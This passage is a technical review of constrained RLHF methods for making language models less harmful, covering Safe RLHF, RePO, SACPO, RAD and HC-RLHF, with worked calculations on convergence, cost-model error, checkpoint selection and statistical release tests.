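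The step sizes favoured this outcome. Li and colleagues say they deliberately chose values that would make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for the language model was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and their multiplier step of 0.5 was 12 to 50 times as large. The results show that the optimistic method tolerates aggressive steps, but not that the standard method fails at ordinary ones. With ordinary steps, a developer might get a stable run without a new algorithm.

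#### Optimism on one side

The theorem requires predictions of both the policy and the multiplier. The implementation Li and colleagues describe uses ordinary PPO for the policy and applies the correction 2g_t − g_{t−1} only to the multiplier's gradient. Moskovitz and colleagues prove in a lemma that optimism in only one player does not guarantee convergence in general, but their counterexample has no KL penalty.

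The two-action problem with β = 0.05 shows how much the penalty matters. The table gives the change in distance to the solution per round, for starting points near it and a step size of 0.6 on both sides. This calculation is not from Li and colleagues' paper.

| Update order | KL penalty | Ordinary multiplier | Optimistic multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | none | grows 3.7% | grows 0.3% |
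| Both at once | β = 0.05 | grows 2.3% | shrinks 1.3% |
| Policy first | none | no change | shrinks 3.9% |
| Policy first | β = 0.05 | shrinks 1.5% | shrinks 5.4% |

When the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously, neither the KL penalty nor the optimistic multiplier stabilises the run alone at this step size, but the two together do. Applying optimism only to the multiplier is therefore a reasonable choice for constrained RLHF, even though the published theorem does not cover it. The optimistic correction is also equivalent to PI control with equal gains, applied here to the logarithm of the multiplier, so the experiment can count as evidence for the controllers that Stooke and colleagues tested on robots.

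### A test with 70 million parameters

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on prompts from a 10,000-example version of the same dataset. For each batch of responses, the method takes ten multiplier steps and then one PPO update of the policy. With a step size of 0.5, the ten steps together change the multiplier by five times the measured violation, unless the multiplier reaches zero or its cap. An average violation of 0.2 would therefore raise the multiplier by 1 before the policy is updated.

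The method minimises the Lagrangian, whose average over five random seeds fell steadily and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues interpret this as convergence. But a level Lagrangian is weak evidence of safety. In the toy problem at λ = 1, for example, it has the same value for every policy, safe or unsafe. Individual runs can also fluctuate while the average over seeds stays level. Liu and colleagues do not report a plot of each run's cost against the threshold, which would have shown whether each run settled at a safe policy.

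The paper's convergence theorem does not guarantee anything about the last policy in this experiment. It assumes that the objective is strongly curved in the multiplier, but the Lagrangian here is linear in it. Even if its assumptions held, the theorem would bound only an average over training rounds.

### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

A run that converges perfectly can still produce a model that is harmful on some prompts. The constraint limits the mean cost over all prompts and responses, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

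Weak violation lets errors cancel in the same way between training rounds, but here they cancel within a single policy, so no last-iterate theorem can remove them. Even the optimal policy may give harmful answers, because the multiplier gives harm the same weight on every prompt, and a large enough reward outweighs that penalty.

The mix of prompts determines how much harm the constraint permits. Suppose the model's answers have a cost of −10 on ordinary prompts and 5 on dangerous ones. The average cost stays below zero until two thirds of the prompts are dangerous. Adding ordinary prompts to the training set therefore loosens the constraint even if the threshold stays the same. Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix in every round, so even an unchanged threshold would not have set the same limit on harm from round to round.

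#### Rectified policy optimisation

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), counts only positive costs:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\,[c(x,y)]_+\big].$$

The bracket is now inside the average, as in strong violation. In each batch, the program trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for a weighted combination of helpfulness and lower cost.

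The penalty λ grows in proportion to the average positive cost until it reaches a cap, and it never falls. This removes the usual cycle, in which a falling multiplier lets the policy become unsafe again. λ can also only rise in the toy problem with a budget of zero. However, if early training raises λ too far, later training cannot lower it. No finite penalty can rule out harm completely, because the KL term leaves some probability on every response the reference model might give.

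Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the threshold but which gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the prompts. Further training with the usual constraint on average cost did not make it any safer. RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They then compared finished models. For Alpaca-7B, they used the models that the developers of Safe RLHF and of SACPO, a stepwise alternative, released. For Llama 3.2-3B, they trained models with all three methods themselves. The cost model scored responses to test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, and GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set of prompts.

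| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Unsafe, by cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
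| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The released Safe RLHF model has a mean cost far below any threshold used to train the Beaver models, yet the cost model still classifies about one in eleven of its responses as unsafe. RePO cut the unsafe share by more than half for both starting models, and its average helpfulness score was higher than Safe RLHF's. On Alpaca-7B, the two methods had similar mean costs, which suggests RePO changed how harm was distributed and not only its average. On Llama 3.2-3B, RePO also had a much lower mean cost, so a stronger penalty could explain part of the gain.

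#### Limits on the whole distribution

A developer can also constrain the worst responses as a group. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises this average for each prompt, instead of the average over all responses. This method applies CVaR to the reward, but a developer could also use CVaR to limit a harm cost.

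*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Its method, RAD, lines up the two distributions from lowest to highest cost and adds up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower. The constraint requires this total to reach a set minimum. The paper reports that RAD gave less harmful responses than Safe RLHF at competitive helpfulness, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

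However, a model with a worse tail can still satisfy the unweighted version of this constraint. Suppose the reference model's costs are −1 in 90% of cases and 5 in the rest, and the new model's are −5 and 10, respectively. The improvement in the first group adds 3.6 to the total and the deterioration in the second counts as zero, so the new model would meet any required minimum up to 3.6 even though its harmful answers have become worse. The RAD paper also has a weighted version, which would reject this model if all the weight were on the worst tenth.

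### The judge of the final model

The two right-hand columns of the table differ on both the level of harm and which model is safer. The released Safe RLHF model is safer than SACPO's according to the cost model but less safe according to GPT-4. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced SACPO, also reports better harmlessness for SACPO than for Safe RLHF. The different prompts may explain some of the disagreement, but so may the choice of judge, since Safe RLHF trains directly against a cost model.

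If the cost model classifies an unsafe response as safe, such training rewards it as much as a response that is safe. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the cost models for the second and third rounds classified about 85% of responses correctly. Their error rate of about 15% is much larger than the 2.45% of the final model's responses that crowdworkers found harmful. The comparison is rough because the test responses came from a different mix, but it shows why a developer cannot confirm a low harm rate with the cost model alone.

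The same problem limits the evidence from Li and colleagues, who scored their final models with the same reward and cost models they used in training. Their results support the claim that the optimistic method solved the stated optimisation problem better, but showing that the resulting model was safer would require an independent judge.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer can save several checkpoints and compare them on prompts not used in training, instead of automatically deploying the last one. The comparison has to include helpfulness, since a model that refuses every request may have the lowest safety cost.

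As in the simulated tasks, the search favours lucky measurements, so the winner's measured cost is likely to be too low.

The simplest correction is to choose a checkpoint with one set of prompts and test it once on another. If the developer has only one set, each checkpoint needs a stricter test. With 20 checkpoints, the developer can keep the overall chance of error at 5% by limiting each test's error rate to 0.25%, which requires nearly three times as many prompts for the same margin.

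A developer who cares about the share of harmful responses should measure it directly. If a trusted judge finds no harmful responses to 299 randomly chosen prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate for such prompts is below 1%. Even one harmful response among the 299 would weaken that conclusion.

### A statistical test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into training. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some prompts for a safety test. It then trains one candidate model on the others and uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on its mean cost:

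$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the costs on m test prompts, and the factor t comes from Student's t-distribution. The method returns the model if U is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model. The probability of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ.

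This guarantee covers the single model that the developer would deploy. It needs no Slater condition or proof that training converges, because it depends only on testing the finished model. It assumes that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts and that the average cost is approximately normally distributed. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, the measured mean cost must be only about 0.2 below the threshold.

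To make passing the final test more likely, HC-RLHF trains against a stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. The published multiple depends on both the batch size and the test set size. With a batch of 64 responses and the same figures, the training margin would be about 6.9, far more than the final test requires.

#### What the trials tested

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the threshold of zero. If the trials were independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the guaranteed failure limit of δ = 0.1. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

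In a second experiment, the team trained Llama 3.2-3B with each method once at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12. The HC-RLHF models met all five thresholds, while the Safe RLHF models met the first three but missed −9 and −12. Safe RLHF trains toward the threshold itself, so even a well-converged model could easily end slightly above it. The misses are therefore stronger evidence for the value of a margin than for instability.

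HC-RLHF also beat Safe RLHF in GPT-4's ratings of answers to 100 test prompts, by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness, with the rest tied. A stricter constraint cannot raise the best achievable value of the training objective, so the gain in helpfulness suggests that the Safe RLHF run did not reach its optimum.

A more basic problem is that a cost below zero in HC-RLHF does not imply that a response is safe. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that give Safe RLHF's cost scale a meaningful zero. A developer could fix this by adding those labels, or by applying the same kind of test to the share of responses that human judges consider harmful. The second option would also prevent safe answers from offsetting harmful ones.

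Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer tests ten unsafe models, each on fresh prompts with δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one passes can reach 65%. Reusing test prompts is worse, because the developer may gradually adapt the models to them.

### Margins, merged weights and stored models

Lowering the threshold is an easy but inefficient way to remove rare harms. If the costs of the released Safe RLHF model followed a normal distribution, a mean of −12.5 and an unsafe share of 9.4% would imply a standard deviation of about 9.5. With the same standard deviation, the mean would have to fall to about −22 before only 1% of responses were unsafe. Training for such a low mean could also produce many needless refusals.

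The SACPO paper reports that a variant of its method that averages model weights worked well in practice. But neither the average-iterate theorems nor safety tests of the original models cover the averaged model, so the developer has to test it like any other checkpoint.

Storing the models separately keeps the average-iterate guarantee where one exists. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a thousand checkpoints need about 14 terabytes. Storage would be much smaller with low-rank adapters, the small sets of extra weights that Liu and colleagues trained in their Pythia test. For a 7B model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a rank-16 adapter on two square weight matrices per layer needs about 17 megabytes, so a thousand adapters need about 17 gigabytes, plus 14 gigabytes for one copy of the base model.

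A mixture of models remains unsafe against a determined user even if it takes less storage. If three of ten stored models would answer a dangerous request and the system draws a new model for each conversation, a user who tries five times has an 83% chance of reaching one of them. A single model that answers the request 30% of the time gives the user the same chance of getting an answer. When one harmful answer is enough, the developer needs to limit the probability of harm for that particular request, not the average over models or prompts.
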